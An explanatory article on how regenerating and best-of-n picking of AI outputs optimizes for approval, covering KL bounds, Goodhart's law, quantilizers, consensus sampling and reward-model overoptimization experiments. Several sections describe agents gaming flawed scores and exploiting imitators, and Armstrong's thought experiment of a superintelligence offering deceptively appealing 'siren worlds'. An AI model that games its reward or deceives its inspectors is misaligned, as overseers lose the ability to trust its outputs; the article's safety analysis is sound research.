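# Regenerating and cherry-picking AI outputs: how human selection optimizes for approval

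## How redrawing and choosing change what a random system gives

A chatbot user who dislikes an answer can regenerate it, and someone illustrating an article can cherry-pick one of four pictures from an image generator. Both practices leave the model unchanged but affect which outputs people see, because users keep the ones they like. This usually improves the results, but it can also favour outputs that merely look good. If a company later trains a model on what its users kept, the model picks up the same bias.

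### Why the same request gives different outputs

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. An early pick affects everything after it, so two answers to the same question can be very different. Most image generators refine random noise into a picture, so starting from different noise produces a different picture.

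A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of tokens. At zero, the software always takes the most probable token, which should give identical text every time but often does not. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (He and Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) reports that an open model produced 80 different texts when sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The responses differed because servers process many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the chips add numbers, which changes the rounding errors. When Thinking Machines kept the order constant, all 1,000 texts matched.

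The *base distribution* is the probability of a system producing each possible output before anyone selects, and a *draw* is one output sampled from it. The *judge* is whoever accepts, rejects or ranks the draws, which may be a user, an overseer or a second model trained to imitate them. *Approval* is the judge's verdict when choosing. *True value* is how good the output is by the standard the same judge would apply with full knowledge and enough time. For example, a lawyer may approve a fluent brief and later find that one of the cases it cites does not exist.

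### Redrawing until accepted

The simplest procedure is to generate one output at a time and stop at the first one the judge approves. ChatGPT users can do this with any response, using the retry control described in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*.

Suppose that the base distribution gives an output y the probability P(y), that the judge accepts y with probability a(y) on seeing it, and that the judge accepts a share p of all draws. The chance that the first draw is y and passes is P(y) × a(y). With probability 1 − p the first draw fails, and the process starts again from exactly the same position. Adding up all the rounds gives y a final probability of P(y) × a(y) / p. This is the base distribution conditioned on approval. If the judge applies a fixed yes-or-no standard, the rejected outputs disappear and the rest keep their old proportions to one another. (A user who tires and lowers the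 standard after the fifth attempt gets a weaker version of the same thing.)

Whether redrawing helps depends on which answers the user accepts. Suppose a model is wrong 20% of the time, and a user accepts right answers with probability 0.3 and wrong but pleasing ones with probability 0.6. Out of 1,000 draws, 800 are right and 200 are wrong. The user would accept 240 of the right answers and 120 of the wrong ones, so a third of the accepted answers would be wrong. If the two acceptance rates were swapped, the user would accept 480 right answers and 60 wrong ones, and the error rate would fall to 11%. If the acceptance rates were equal, the error rate would stay at 20% however often the user redrew.

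The model and the button are the same in both cases, and only the link between approval and error determines whether redrawing raises or lowers the error rate. Being stricter lowers the error rate only if it cuts the acceptance of wrong answers by a larger proportion than that of right ones. If the first user becomes twice as strict and accepts right answers with probability 0.15 and wrong ones with probability 0.3, a third of the accepted answers are still wrong, and the user needs between five and six draws on average to accept one, instead of just under three.

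### Choosing the best of several

In the other procedure, *best-of-n*, the system makes n draws and the judge keeps the favourite. No output has to meet a fixed standard, so if all four pictures are poor, the judge still keeps the least poor one.

Everything the system might produce can be ranked from least to most liked, with positions running from 0 to 1. A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere in that range. The best of n draws lands below a point u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ. The chance that the best draw falls in the lower half is therefore 1/4 with two draws and 1/16 with four.

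### Measuring how far selection has moved the outputs

Comparing the two procedures requires a common measure of selection pressure, meaning how far the distribution of outputs people keep is from the base distribution. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the logarithm of the ratio of an output's probability after selection to its probability before, averaged over the outputs people keep. It is zero if selection changed nothing. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and one bit is about 0.69 nats.

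For redrawing with a yes-or-no judge who accepts a share p of outputs, the answer is log(1/p), as OpenAI notes in a post on the mathematics of Goodhart's law. The reason is short: every output that survives has become exactly 1/p times as likely as before. (If the judge's verdict on one and the same output varies from moment to moment, log(1/p) is an upper limit.)

For best-of-n without ties, the formula is log n − (n − 1)/n. Selection makes an output at position u on the line n × uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as before, and averaging the logarithm of that factor over the winners gives the formula. The count would be log n if the winner always came from the very top, and the second term subtracts for winners that come from lower down.

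A judge who redraws until something from the top sixteenth appears (p = 1/16) applies 2.77 nats of pressure, while a judge who takes the best of 16 applies 1.84 after the deduction. Both look at 16 draws on average, but the redrawing judge always ends up in the top sixteenth, while the best of 16 falls there only 64% of the time. The second judge would need 42 or 43 draws per choice to apply as much pressure as the first.

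For years researchers treated the best-of-n formula for divergence as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound. In their counterexample, a system has two equally likely outputs, and the judge prefers one of them. The best of n draws is the preferred output unless all n draws give the other one. The true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula grows without limit as n increases. The bound is nearly exact when each possible output is so improbable that the same one rarely appears twice in n draws, which is true of most long texts but not of one-word answers. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, extended the bound to systems with continuous outputs, including the diffusion models behind many image generators.

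A person choosing by hand applies only modest selection pressure, because the pressure grows with the logarithm of the number of draws. In *Adding Bits Beats AI Slop*, the writer Gwern roughly estimated that one Midjourney illustration took five to ten rounds of picking one picture out of four, at under 2 bits each, or less than 20 bits in all. Naming one picture out of four takes 2 bits, but the KL formula gives only about 0.9 bits a round, because the favourite might well have come up on a single draw anyway. Even so, Gwern's upper limit for the picking was as high as the one for the written prompt.

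A small amount of selection can have a considerable effect. The user who raised the error from 20% to 33% applied about one nat. But redrawing can make an output at most 1/p times as likely as it was, and best-of-n at most n times. The same limit underlies the quantilizer, a proposed agent that picks at random from the top fraction of a trusted distribution.

### Goodhart's law: overstatement and reversal

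KL divergence measures how hard someone has selected, but not whether the selection did any good. The standard reference on that question is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed of monetary policy in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once governments try to use them for control. The familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," came later. In redrawing and best-of-n, the measure is approval, which is supposed to track true value.

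The law covers two different failures. In *overstatement*, the selected outputs are better than average but worse than the judge thinks, so a user should keep choosing but assume the result is worse than it seems. In *reversal*, selecting more heavily for approval lowers true value, so a user would do better to take the first draft.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, treat a measure as the goal plus an error, and model optimization as keeping only cases above a threshold score and then raising the threshold. If true value and error are independent and follow bell curves of equal width, an output that the judge rates two points above average is, on average, one point above average in true value, so the judge is right to prefer it but overestimates its advantage by a factor of two. In this case, which they call benign, true value keeps rising with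 the threshold, but among outputs that clear a very high threshold, approval is almost useless for telling which is better.

The benefit of choosing the highest-scoring output depends on scoring errors rarely getting very large. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* shows that if errors are independent of the goal and "heavy-tailed", so that enormous errors are rare but not vanishingly so, hard optimization stops helping because the highest scores come mostly from huge errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves a version of this result for models trained on a learned measure of human preference, some of which can reach arbitrarily high scores while being no more useful than the model they started from. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which over-optimizing is useless, from a strong form, in which it does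 harm. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes how the weak form gives way to the strong one as the tail of the error grows heavier relative to that of the goal.

Majka and El-Mhamdi also drop the assumption that the error is independent of the goal, and construct a case in which large errors occur mainly where the goal is low. Raising the score then drives the goal toward its minimum, and does so faster when the error has a lighter tail, contrary to what the earlier results suggest. The example of the user who prefers wrong but pleasing answers is a simpler, related case. It involves no heavy tails, and the first redraw already does damage.

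Choosing from more drafts can also help at first and only later make the results worse. Suppose 99% of a model's drafts are honest, with true values spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the judge ranks these perfectly. The other 1% are fabrications with a true value of 0, but they are so impressive that the judge rates them all above every honest draft. Best-of-n then gives the following results.

| Drafts per choice (n) | Selection pressure (nats) | Chance that a fabrication wins | Average true value |
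|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1% | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 4% | 0.77 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 10% | 0.82 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 15% | 0.80 |
| 70 | 3.26 | 51% | 0.49 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 63% | 0.36 |

The judge gains from choosing among up to about ten drafts. Beyond that the gains shrink, and at 70 drafts the judge would do slightly better by accepting a single draft without looking at it. The judge's own ratings keep rising throughout the table. Experiments are needed to determine how often real judges and models behave this way, and the answer varies with the task.

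### Why the optimization is easy to miss

Redrawing until a draft is acceptable changes which outputs people see, even though no single part of the system is an optimizer. The model samples from the same probabilities on the tenth request as on the first, the button resends the request, and the user decides whether each draft will do. In guidance that the National Law Review quotes, the US Copyright Office likens revising and resubmitting a prompt to "re-rolling" dice, which gives the user more outputs to select from but no more control over the process. This is correct for each roll, but someone who rolls a fair die until a six comes up and shows only the last roll will always show a six.

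Rejected outputs also tend to disappear from view. On OpenAI's user forum, ZhurinovBeket complained in *Where are options for choosing better answers in ChatGPT?* that earlier answers vanished after a retry, and a reply explained that the new response now replaces the old one. In another thread, *Urgent regression* (2026), users reported that the arrows for paging through earlier versions disappeared when they reloaded a conversation. One of them recovered the lost drafts from an export of the raw account data, so other users may be able to recover theirs too. People who are later shown the chosen output can rarely do this, because a shared ChatGPT link, according to OpenAI, may include only a single response.

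Scientists already know this problem as p-hacking, which means trying one analysis after another until a result reaches statistical significance, then publishing only that result. Language models make this easy. *Prompt-Hacking* (2025) counts failure to report the number of unsuccessful prompts among the oversights that undermine replication. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, add that the usual check may not catch the problem, because anyone who reruns the published prompt on the same model may well get the same result.

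Thomas and colleagues tested a remedy for this hidden selection, which was to rerun the same prompts and settings on the next model to be released, since no researcher could have tuned against it. They used two questions with known answers: what share of peer reviews from 2020, before public chatbots, a model would label as AI-written, and whether people in a food-diary study ate less on the second of two days, with no intervention in between. Some prompts and settings produced a false effect on the original model. That effect failed to carry over to the new model in 73.9% of cases on the first question and 72.7% on the second, so rerunning on a new model exposes much of the hidden selection, but not all of it.

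## A random-choice safeguard and an operator who keeps redrawing

The quantilizer is a design for an AI agent that, for safety, chooses its actions partly at random. Jessica Taylor proposed it while working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. It is meant for cases in which the agent's programmed goal leaves out something its operators care about. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of an agent that is programmed to make money on the stock market but not to avoid causing a crash. If it searches for the single most profitable action, it may well cause one. A quantilizer instead picks at random from a set of fairly good actions. But an operator who rejects the pick and asks for another restores part of the search that the design removed.

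### How random choice limits harm

A quantilizer needs a base distribution of actions, a score for each action and a fraction q. The base distribution might be the actions a person could take, weighted by how likely they are to take each one. The quantilizer ranks the actions by score, keeps the highest-scoring ones until their base probabilities add up to q, and picks one of these at random in proportion to its base probability. With q = 1 it imitates the base distribution, and as q shrinks towards zero it approaches an agent that always takes the top-scoring action.

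A quantilizer with q = 0.1 discards nine tenths of the base probability and scales up the rest tenfold. The safety guarantee follows from the fact that no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was. Let P(a) be the base probability of an action a, Q(a) the quantilizer's probability of taking it, and c(a) the harm it does, which is zero or more. The expected harm is the sum of Q(a) × c(a) over all actions. Since Q(a) is at most P(a)/q, that sum is at most 1/q times the expected harm of the base distribution. The expected harm is therefore at most ten times the base level for an agent that picks from the top 10%, and at most a hundred times for one that picks from the top 1%.

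The proof assumes nothing about c except that it is never negative. The operators do not have to know which actions are harmful, or even what kinds of harm are possible, as long as the base distribution rarely leads to harm.

Taylor also proved that no other agent can get a higher expected score under the same limit. If an agent made some action more than 1/q times as likely as the base distribution does, it would exceed the limit for a cost function that puts all the harm on that action. An agent that stays within the limit for every cost function must therefore keep each action's probability at or below P(a)/q. It scores highest by giving the best actions their maximum probability until the probabilities add up to 1, which is what a quantilizer does.

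GreaterWrong's reference page *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than a practical design. But its guarantee also applies when someone keeps the best of ten drafts from an ordinary chatbot. No draft is then more than ten times as likely to be the result as it would be if the model wrote only one, which is the same limit a quantilizer sets with q = 0.1.

### What extra draws do to the guarantee

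The 1/q limit holds for a single draw. An operator who keeps the best of n draws from the quantilizer can make an action up to n times as likely as it is in a single draw, so the limit rises to n/q. An operator who redraws until satisfied can make it up to 1/p times as likely, where p is the share of draws the operator accepts, so the limit rises to 1/(qp).

Suppose that one action in 10,000 from the base distribution is catastrophic, and that q is 0.1. A single draw from the quantilizer then carries a risk of at most 1 in 1,000. With the best of ten draws the risk is at most 1 in 100. For an operator who accepts only one draw in 50, it is at most 1 in 20, or 500 times the base risk. (On the logarithmic scale for selection pressure, the quantilizer contributes 2.3 nats and a yes-or-no operator this strict another 3.9.)

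These figures are worst cases. The last one requires every catastrophic action to be in the top tenth by score and the operator to accept every one that comes up. Out of 50,000 draws from the quantilizer, 50 would then be catastrophic, and the 1,000 draws that the operator accepts would include all 50. If the operator's choices were unrelated to harm, the operator would accept only about one of the 50, and the risk would stay at 1 in 1,000. An operator who noticed the danger in all but one of every 500 catastrophic draws would reduce the risk to 1 in 10,000, the level of the base distribution.

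*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-$N$ Inference-time Scaling* (2026) simulates a system that discards outputs that fail a safety filter and keeps the highest-scoring of the rest. More draws led to more harm when selection favoured unsafe outputs, because some passed the filter and were more likely than safe ones to be scored much too high. When scoring errors were equally large for both kinds of output, the system had stopped choosing unsafe ones by 32 draws.

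The number of draws also limits what an operator can find. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that best-of-n returns only outputs that the base distribution can produce, and that its chance of finding a rare exploit depends on the exploit's base probability and on n. If a quantilizer produces a particular harmful output once in 1,000 draws, an operator who draws ten times has about a 1% chance of seeing it, and would need about 693 draws for an even chance.

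Long tasks are more dangerous because the factors multiply. A writer who picks the better of two drafts for each of 20 paragraphs at most doubles the probability of any one paragraph, but can make a particular complete text about a million (2²⁰) times as likely. MIRI lists repeated games among the situations that ordinary quantilizers handle badly. In one of Taylor's examples, a trading program decides every minute whether to buy or sell one share, with even odds in the base distribution. Unknown to its operators, another computer records each decision as a 1 or a 0 and, after a million decisions, runs the result as software. No single decision becomes more than twice as likely as before, but the whole sequence could form a dangerous program that random trading would almost never produce.

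If each decision causes a separate harm, the expected total harm rises only by the factor for a single decision. The multiplication matters for harms that depend on a combination of decisions, such as a security hole that opens only when two pieces of code are used together.

### Siren worlds

Stuart Armstrong's "siren worlds" argument is a reason to expect that the outputs people like best will include harmful ones. In this thought experiment, a malevolent superintelligence can only design future worlds, each with a plan for bringing it about. People inspect the designs, and the one they approve becomes real. The AI would offer a siren world, which looks irresistible when inspected but is hideous in the places nobody thinks to check. Much would go unchecked, because a world is far more complicated than any list of checks.

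Armstrong then removes the AI from the scenario. Siren worlds are possible whether or not anybody designs them, so an unlimited search for the world that best passes inspection would eventually find one. The search could also end in a "marketing world", where everything serves to impress the inspector but no malice is hidden. A truly good world would rarely win, because its inhabitants would not spend their time proclaiming their happiness to possible observers. Adding an automatic check or a summary score does not solve the problem, because the search then favours worlds that do well on it and also impress the inspector.

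Armstrong proposes searching less. People could inspect only a thousand random worlds, or only the about 33 million that could follow from 25 yes-or-no decisions, or choose at random among all the worlds that seem acceptable. A small sample is unlikely to contain a siren world, though it may not contain a good one either.

One critic replied that the best-looking world need not be worse than the others. If looks and quality are unrelated among the acceptable worlds, the best-looking one is on average as good as a random pick. Armstrong's conclusion requires better-looking worlds to tend to be worse near the top of the ranking. Another commenter suggested this could happen because real improvements become harder to find as a world gets better, while the inspector's errors remain just as easy to exploit. This is plausible, but it is an empirical claim, and the answer may differ between worlds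 and chatbot drafts.

The same critic also doubted that the size of the search matters. It matters for best-of-n, but not for redrawing until accepted. In Armstrong's illustration, one world in 10¹⁰⁰ is acceptable and one in 10¹²⁰ is a siren or marketing world. Someone who picks the best of 10¹⁰² worlds will see about a hundred acceptable ones, but any siren in the sample will beat them all, and the probability that the sample contains one is about 10⁻¹⁸. Someone who stops at the first acceptable world gets a siren with a probability of only about 10⁻²⁰, however long the search takes. Armstrong agreed that stopping at the first acceptable world was better than the original proposal.

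Those figures are made up, and the advantage of stopping early depends on them. Another commenter argued that a world run by an AI with slightly wrong values might pass inspection easily, and that such worlds could be far more common than good ones. Most worlds that passed would then be bad, so stopping at the first one would give little protection.

Paul Christiano, whose work on defining good outcomes had inspired the thought experiment, asked why anyone would make the search more powerful than the evaluation. This happens easily with chatbots, because pressing retry takes a second while checking a legal brief can take hours. A user can therefore produce far more drafts than they can check properly.

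### When quantilizing beats imitating or optimizing

An agent can also be safe and useless, so a fair test has to count benefits as well as harm. In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) compared quantilizing with two simpler strategies, imitating the base distribution and optimizing (taking the action with the highest score). Carey treats an action's true performance as its visible score plus a hidden part that the score omits. The hidden part can be negative, but its average over the base distribution is at least −k. Carey proves which strategy has the best guaranteed performance under three assumptions about the hidden part.

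In the first case, the hidden part has an upper limit but no lower one, so an action may be far worse than its score but never much better. Quantilizing then gives the best guarantee. If the upper limit is zero, the guarantee is the average score of the top fraction minus k/q. Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and k is 1. Imitation guarantees 50 − 1 = 49. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 guarantees 95 − 10 = 85, but with q = 0.01 the guarantee falls to 99.5 − 100 = −0.5. An operator who keeps the best of ten draws from the q = 0.1 quantilizer can raise the average score by at most 5 points, but raises the possible hidden loss from 10 to 100.

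If the hidden part instead has a lower limit, the best guarantee comes from either optimizing or imitating. Optimizing is reasonable because even the worst hidden loss is bearable. With no limit in either direction, only imitation has any guarantee. In the base distribution, the large hidden benefits of some ordinary actions may offset the large hidden harms of others, but the top fraction may contain the harms without the benefits. MIRI's account mentions a related weakness, that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

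Carey also ran experiments in three simulated environments, in each of which the agent's score differed from what the designer wanted:

- In Mountain Car, the agent should have reached the finish quickly, but its score rewarded being far to the right.
- In Hopper, a simulated robot should have stayed upright and moved forward, but its score rewarded leaning forward.
- In Video Pinball, the score was the game's own, and the designer wanted a high one without the trick of trapping the ball between two bumpers.

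In all three environments, the agent that learned to maximize the score scored high but performed badly by the true standard, and the quantilizers did better. With q = 0.01 the quantilizer clearly beat the imitator in Hopper, but in Mountain Car and Video Pinball the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. Video Pinball was the only environment where the theory gave quantilizers a guarantee. Carey suggests two sources of error that the theorems leave out: the agents learned from a finite sample of human play, and they only approximated the top fraction. The experiments therefore support quantilizing over hard optimization, but give little reason to prefer it to copying competent people.

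### Where a trustworthy base distribution would come from

Every guarantee so far limits harm to a multiple of the harm in the base distribution, so it gives little protection if that harm is large or unknown. An obvious candidate for the base distribution is a language model trained on human writing and prompted with a description of a good, capable person working on the task. AI safety researchers have raised several doubts about this. The model may imitate someone who only believes they are good. When the operator asks for exceptional work, the most probable author may no longer be human, and the model might imitate a deceptive AI posing as a brilliant biologist. A near-perfect model of one person would also put almost all its probability on the one thing that person would do, leaving a quantilizer almost nothing to choose from. In a less accurate model, some of the variety comes from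 the model's mistakes.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) analyses such mistakes for a method closely related to quantilizing. The agent maximizes reward but pays a penalty for straying from an imitation of trusted people. This penalty can fail even if the people are completely safe. In an unfamiliar situation, a careful imitator cannot rule out actions that the people would never take, so it gives them some probability, which the agent can then increase. Cohen and colleagues prove that, with an idealized imitator, an agent can get nearly the maximum reward while staying close to the imitation after a simple event with no precedent. More training data helps extremely slowly, because simple new events keep occurring. They also trained the open language model Mixtral this way, and the agent exploited the imitator's tendency to give simple behaviour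 some probability. They describe the results as bad but not catastrophic.

Their theorem is about the penalty method and does not transfer directly to quantilizers, whose limit on the probability of each action still holds. But that limit depends on how often the imitation takes the action. If people would never take a certain catastrophic action and their imitation takes it once in 10,000 times, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 may take it once in 1,000, and a picky operator may raise that to once in 20. Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain, which would in theory avoid the problem. The exact version is intractable, and they had no practical approximation to test.

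To be 95% confident that no more than one draw in 10,000 is catastrophic, someone would have to check about 30,000 independent draws and find no catastrophe in any of them. The checker would also have to recognize a catastrophe on sight, and the main attraction of the quantilizer was that nobody needed to be able to do that.

### Counting the draws

One remedy is to fix the maximum number of draws in advance and choose q accordingly. To keep the limit at ten times the base risk while allowing up to five draws, the quantilizer must use q = 0.5, because 5/0.5 = 10. With ten draws it must use q = 1, which leaves all the selecting to the operator. With more than ten draws, no value of q guarantees the limit. The same budget works if the operator redraws until an output is acceptable, provided that the operator uses none of the outputs if every draw fails.

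In *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) build a budget of this kind into an algorithm that combines several models. At least s of the models should be safe, although nobody knows which. In each round, the algorithm draws an output from a randomly chosen model and looks up the probability each model gives that output. It accepts the output with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these values divided by the average of all of them. If it accepts nothing in R rounds, it abstains.

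Suppose two of three models are safe. The third outputs a particular program with a hidden security hole with probability 0.3, while each safe model outputs it with probability 0.0003. The algorithm accepts that program only about 0.3% of the time it comes up. The chance that a round produces and accepts it is 0.0003, the same as for a single draw from a safe model.

Kalai and colleagues prove that, for any set of harmful outputs, the risk is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. This bound resembles the n/q limit, but acceptance depends on agreement between models, not on anyone's approval, so looking good doesn't improve a program's chance of being accepted. However, the algorithm also tends to reject excellent outputs that only one model would produce. It will often abstain if safe models rarely agree on probabilities, and Kalai and colleagues note that even harmless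 language models may overlap very little.

Abstaining frustrates users, so *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) modifies the algorithm to always return a response after a limited number of rejections. To compensate, the modified algorithm tries to identify models that are unsafe for the task and excludes them from the group decision. Its safety then depends partly on identifying the right models, whereas the original algorithm could decline to answer.

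### Letting a rejection end the process

The strictest budget allows a single draw per request, which the operator can use or veto but not replace. A veto can only remove outputs, so the risk per request cannot rise above the quantilizer's original limit. The table compares three rules for 50,000 requests in the earlier worst case, where the operator accepts one draw in 50, including every catastrophic one.

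| Rule | Requests that yield an output | Catastrophes, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Redraw until accepted | 50,000 | 2,500 |
| Stop after ten rejected draws | about 9,100 | about 460 |
| One draw with a final veto | 1,000 | 50 |

In every row, one accepted output in 20 may be catastrophic. The stricter rules prevent catastrophes only by delivering fewer outputs, so a recipient should be equally wary of an output under any of the three rules. Delivering fewer outputs is reasonable when doing nothing is safe, as with an optional trade or email, but a poor choice when the user urgently needs an answer.

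The limits also apply to each request separately, so after a veto a user can open a new chat, ask the same question again, and go back to redrawing until an output is accepted. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their method, whose bounds apply to one prompt at a time, so repeated calls can leak more and more hidden information. To be effective, a budget or a veto has to cover the whole task, including new chats and reworded requests.

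The more often an operator rejects draws, the more redrawing loosens the guarantee. Rejecting one draw in 100 because it looks dangerous raises the limit by only about 1%, while rejecting 49 out of 50 for taste raises it fiftyfold. A system could therefore allow redraws for safety with little effect on the limit and restrict redraws for taste. But a dangerous draw is also evidence about the base distribution. If the risk per draw were at most 1 in 1,000, the chance of two catastrophic drafts among ten would be about 1 in 22,000. It is much more likely that the base distribution is worse than the operators believed, in which case they should stop drawing from it.

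## Choosing the best-rated of many candidates

When a judge keeps the best-rated of several drafts, the chosen draft is usually worse than its rating suggests. This happens even if the judge's errors average out to zero, because overrated drafts are more likely to be chosen. Whether the chosen draft keeps getting better as the judge considers more drafts depends on how large the errors are and which drafts they favour.

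### The winner's curse

Bidders at auctions face the same problem. If several companies bid for the same oil field, the highest bid tends to come from the company that overestimated the field's value the most. Thaler (1988) explains that a rational bidder has to distinguish between the object's expected value before the auction and its expected value given that the bid has won.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that the same thing happens to anyone who estimates the value of several options and takes the one with the highest estimate. If the options are equally good and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest of three estimates is too high by about 0.85 on average, and the highest of 30 by about 2, according to a textbook calculation quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

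The overestimate is smaller when the options really differ, because the best one can then win without a lucky error. Smith and Winkler (2007), correcting a simulation in their original paper, found an average overestimate of 0.54 when neighbouring options were one unit apart in value and 0.07 when they were three units apart. (The original paper had put the first figure at 0.22.)

The overestimate also carries over into forecasts. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, points out that anyone who uses the winners' estimates to predict how good the overall results will be will be too optimistic.

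### How much of a high rating is error

In Majka and El-Mhamdi's benign case, a draft's rating R is its true value V plus an independent error E. Both follow normal distributions (bell curves), here with mean 0 and variance 1, so the ratings have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of 16 drafts has an expected rating of 1.77 × 1.41 = 2.50. As before, half of the apparent gain is error, so the winner's expected true value is 1.25.

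If the true value and error are correlated or differ in spread, the winner's expected true value is

m × (Var(V) + Cov(V, E)) / SD(R),

where m is the average height of the best of n draws from a standard normal distribution: 1.03 for 4 draws, 1.77 for 16 and 2.51 for 100.

As a remedy, Smith and Winkler propose combining each rating with what the judge knew beforehand about how much true values and errors vary. In the example, this means halving every rating. The ranking stays the same, so the judge picks the same draft but expects less of it.

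The correction can change the choice when some ratings are more reliable than others. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gave an example with ten boxes of coins. One box is accurately labeled 50. The other nine each contain 45 coins, but their labels may be off by as much as 19 either way, and the highest is 60. Choosing the box with the highest label therefore gives five fewer coins than choosing the accurately labeled one. Other commenters objected that the correction needs an estimate of how much the true values vary, and that it is often unclear where to get one.

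### When a better rating means a worse draft

Now suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 2 and a correlation of −0.75 with true value, so that the judge tends to overrate bad drafts and underrate good ones. This could happen if good drafts state their weak points openly and bad drafts obscure them. The covariance is −0.75 × 1 × 2 = −1.5, and the variance of the ratings is 1 + 4 − 3 = 2, the same as before. The best-rated of 16 drafts still has an expected rating of 2.50, but its expected true value is now 1.77 × (1 − 1.5) / 1.41, or about −0.62, which is worse than that of a draft picked at random.

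In this model, selection lowers true value whenever Var(V) + Cov(V, E) is negative. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, derive the same sum as the covariance between rating and true value. For the sum to be negative, the errors must tend to favour worse drafts and vary more than true value does. If the errors have twice the spread of true value, as here, their correlation with true value has to be below −0.5. If they have the same spread or less, no correlation is strong enough to make the sum negative.

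The ratings have the same distribution in both examples, so the judge cannot use them to tell the examples apart. The second judge would need a separate measure of true value to learn that they should keep the lowest-rated of the 16 drafts, whose expected true value is +0.62.

### Rare, very large errors

With normal errors, the number of drafts changes only m, so more selection either always helps or always hurts. Selection can help at first and then stop helping only if the relation between rating and true value changes near the top of the scale. Very large errors can cause such a change even if they are unrelated to quality.

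In a variation on the first example, one draft in 1,000 has such a large error in its favour that it beats every normal draft, though its quality is only average. The winner has the true value calculated earlier only if none of the n drafts has such an error, which has a probability of 0.999ⁿ. The table compares the three cases.

| Drafts (n) | Winner's rating, normal errors | True value, independent errors | True value, errors favouring bad drafts | True value, one huge error per 1,000 drafts |
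|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | −0.36 | 0.72 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | −0.62 | 1.23 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | −0.89 | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | −1.15 | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | −1.36 | 0.00 |

The last column is a simple version of the heavy-tailed errors in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, which can make selection useless but not harmful. Selection does harm only when the errors favour bad drafts, as they do in the fourth column and in the earlier example, where impressive fabrications ruined best-of-n choices when n was large.

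Someone choosing among four drafts encounters one of the rare errors in about 0.4% of choices, so the errors make almost no difference to that person. They do matter for automated systems that sample hundreds or thousands of answers.

### Experiments with reward models

To find out which of these cases is realistic, researchers need to compare the ratings that decide the choice with a better measure of quality. In most such experiments, the ratings come from a reward model, which is trained on human choices to predict which output people would approve.

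Stiennon and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback*, trained a model to write summaries that scored well on a reward model, then asked people to compare them with reference summaries. A little optimization improved the summaries. With more, people liked them less while the predicted quality kept rising, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences. This training used reinforcement learning, which changes the model's probabilities to raise its score and can optimize much further than picking among drafts. The researchers also tried best-of-n with ROUGE, an automatic measure of how many words a summary shares with a reference text. Quality peaked sooner and at a lower level with ROUGE than with the reward models.

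OpenAI's post on measuring Goodhart's law says that for tasks such as summarization, the decline begins at around 10 nats of selection pressure with reinforcement learning. A judge using best-of-n would need about 60,000 drafts to apply that much pressure. Best-of-n might start to do harm at a different number of drafts, since OpenAI adds that the two methods get different results from the same number of nats. In WebGPT, a system that answers questions by browsing the web, choosing the best of just four answers clearly increased human approval, and choosing the best of 64 beat a version trained by reinforcement learning.

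Experiments of this kind can reuse one large set of answers for every n. OpenAI ranks the answers and calculates how often each would win in a random group of n. With 100 answers and groups of ten, the top answer wins 10% of the time and the second 9.1%, because the second wins only when it is in the group and the top answer is not. Averaging the answers' true values, weighted by how often each answer wins, gives the expected result of best-of-ten.

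Getting people to judge enough answers to trace the whole curve would be expensive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) replaced the people with a "gold-standard" reward model, whose scores counted as true value by definition. Its labels served to train other reward models, called proxies, which then chose the outputs. For best-of-n, the gain in true value followed the formula

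gain = α√K − βK,

where K is the selection pressure in nats and α and β depend on the proxy. The first term stands for the benefit of selection and the second for the growing damage. The gain is greatest at K = (α/2β)² and falls to zero at four times that pressure. Suppose the peak is at 2 nats, which corresponds to the best of about 19 drafts. The judge would then lose the whole gain only at 8 nats, or the best of about 8,100. Since pressure grows so slowly with n, a judge who overshoots the best number somewhat loses little.

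In these experiments, larger language models gained less from the selection than smaller ones but showed about as much overoptimization. Using a better model to write the drafts therefore does not make up for a flawed judge.

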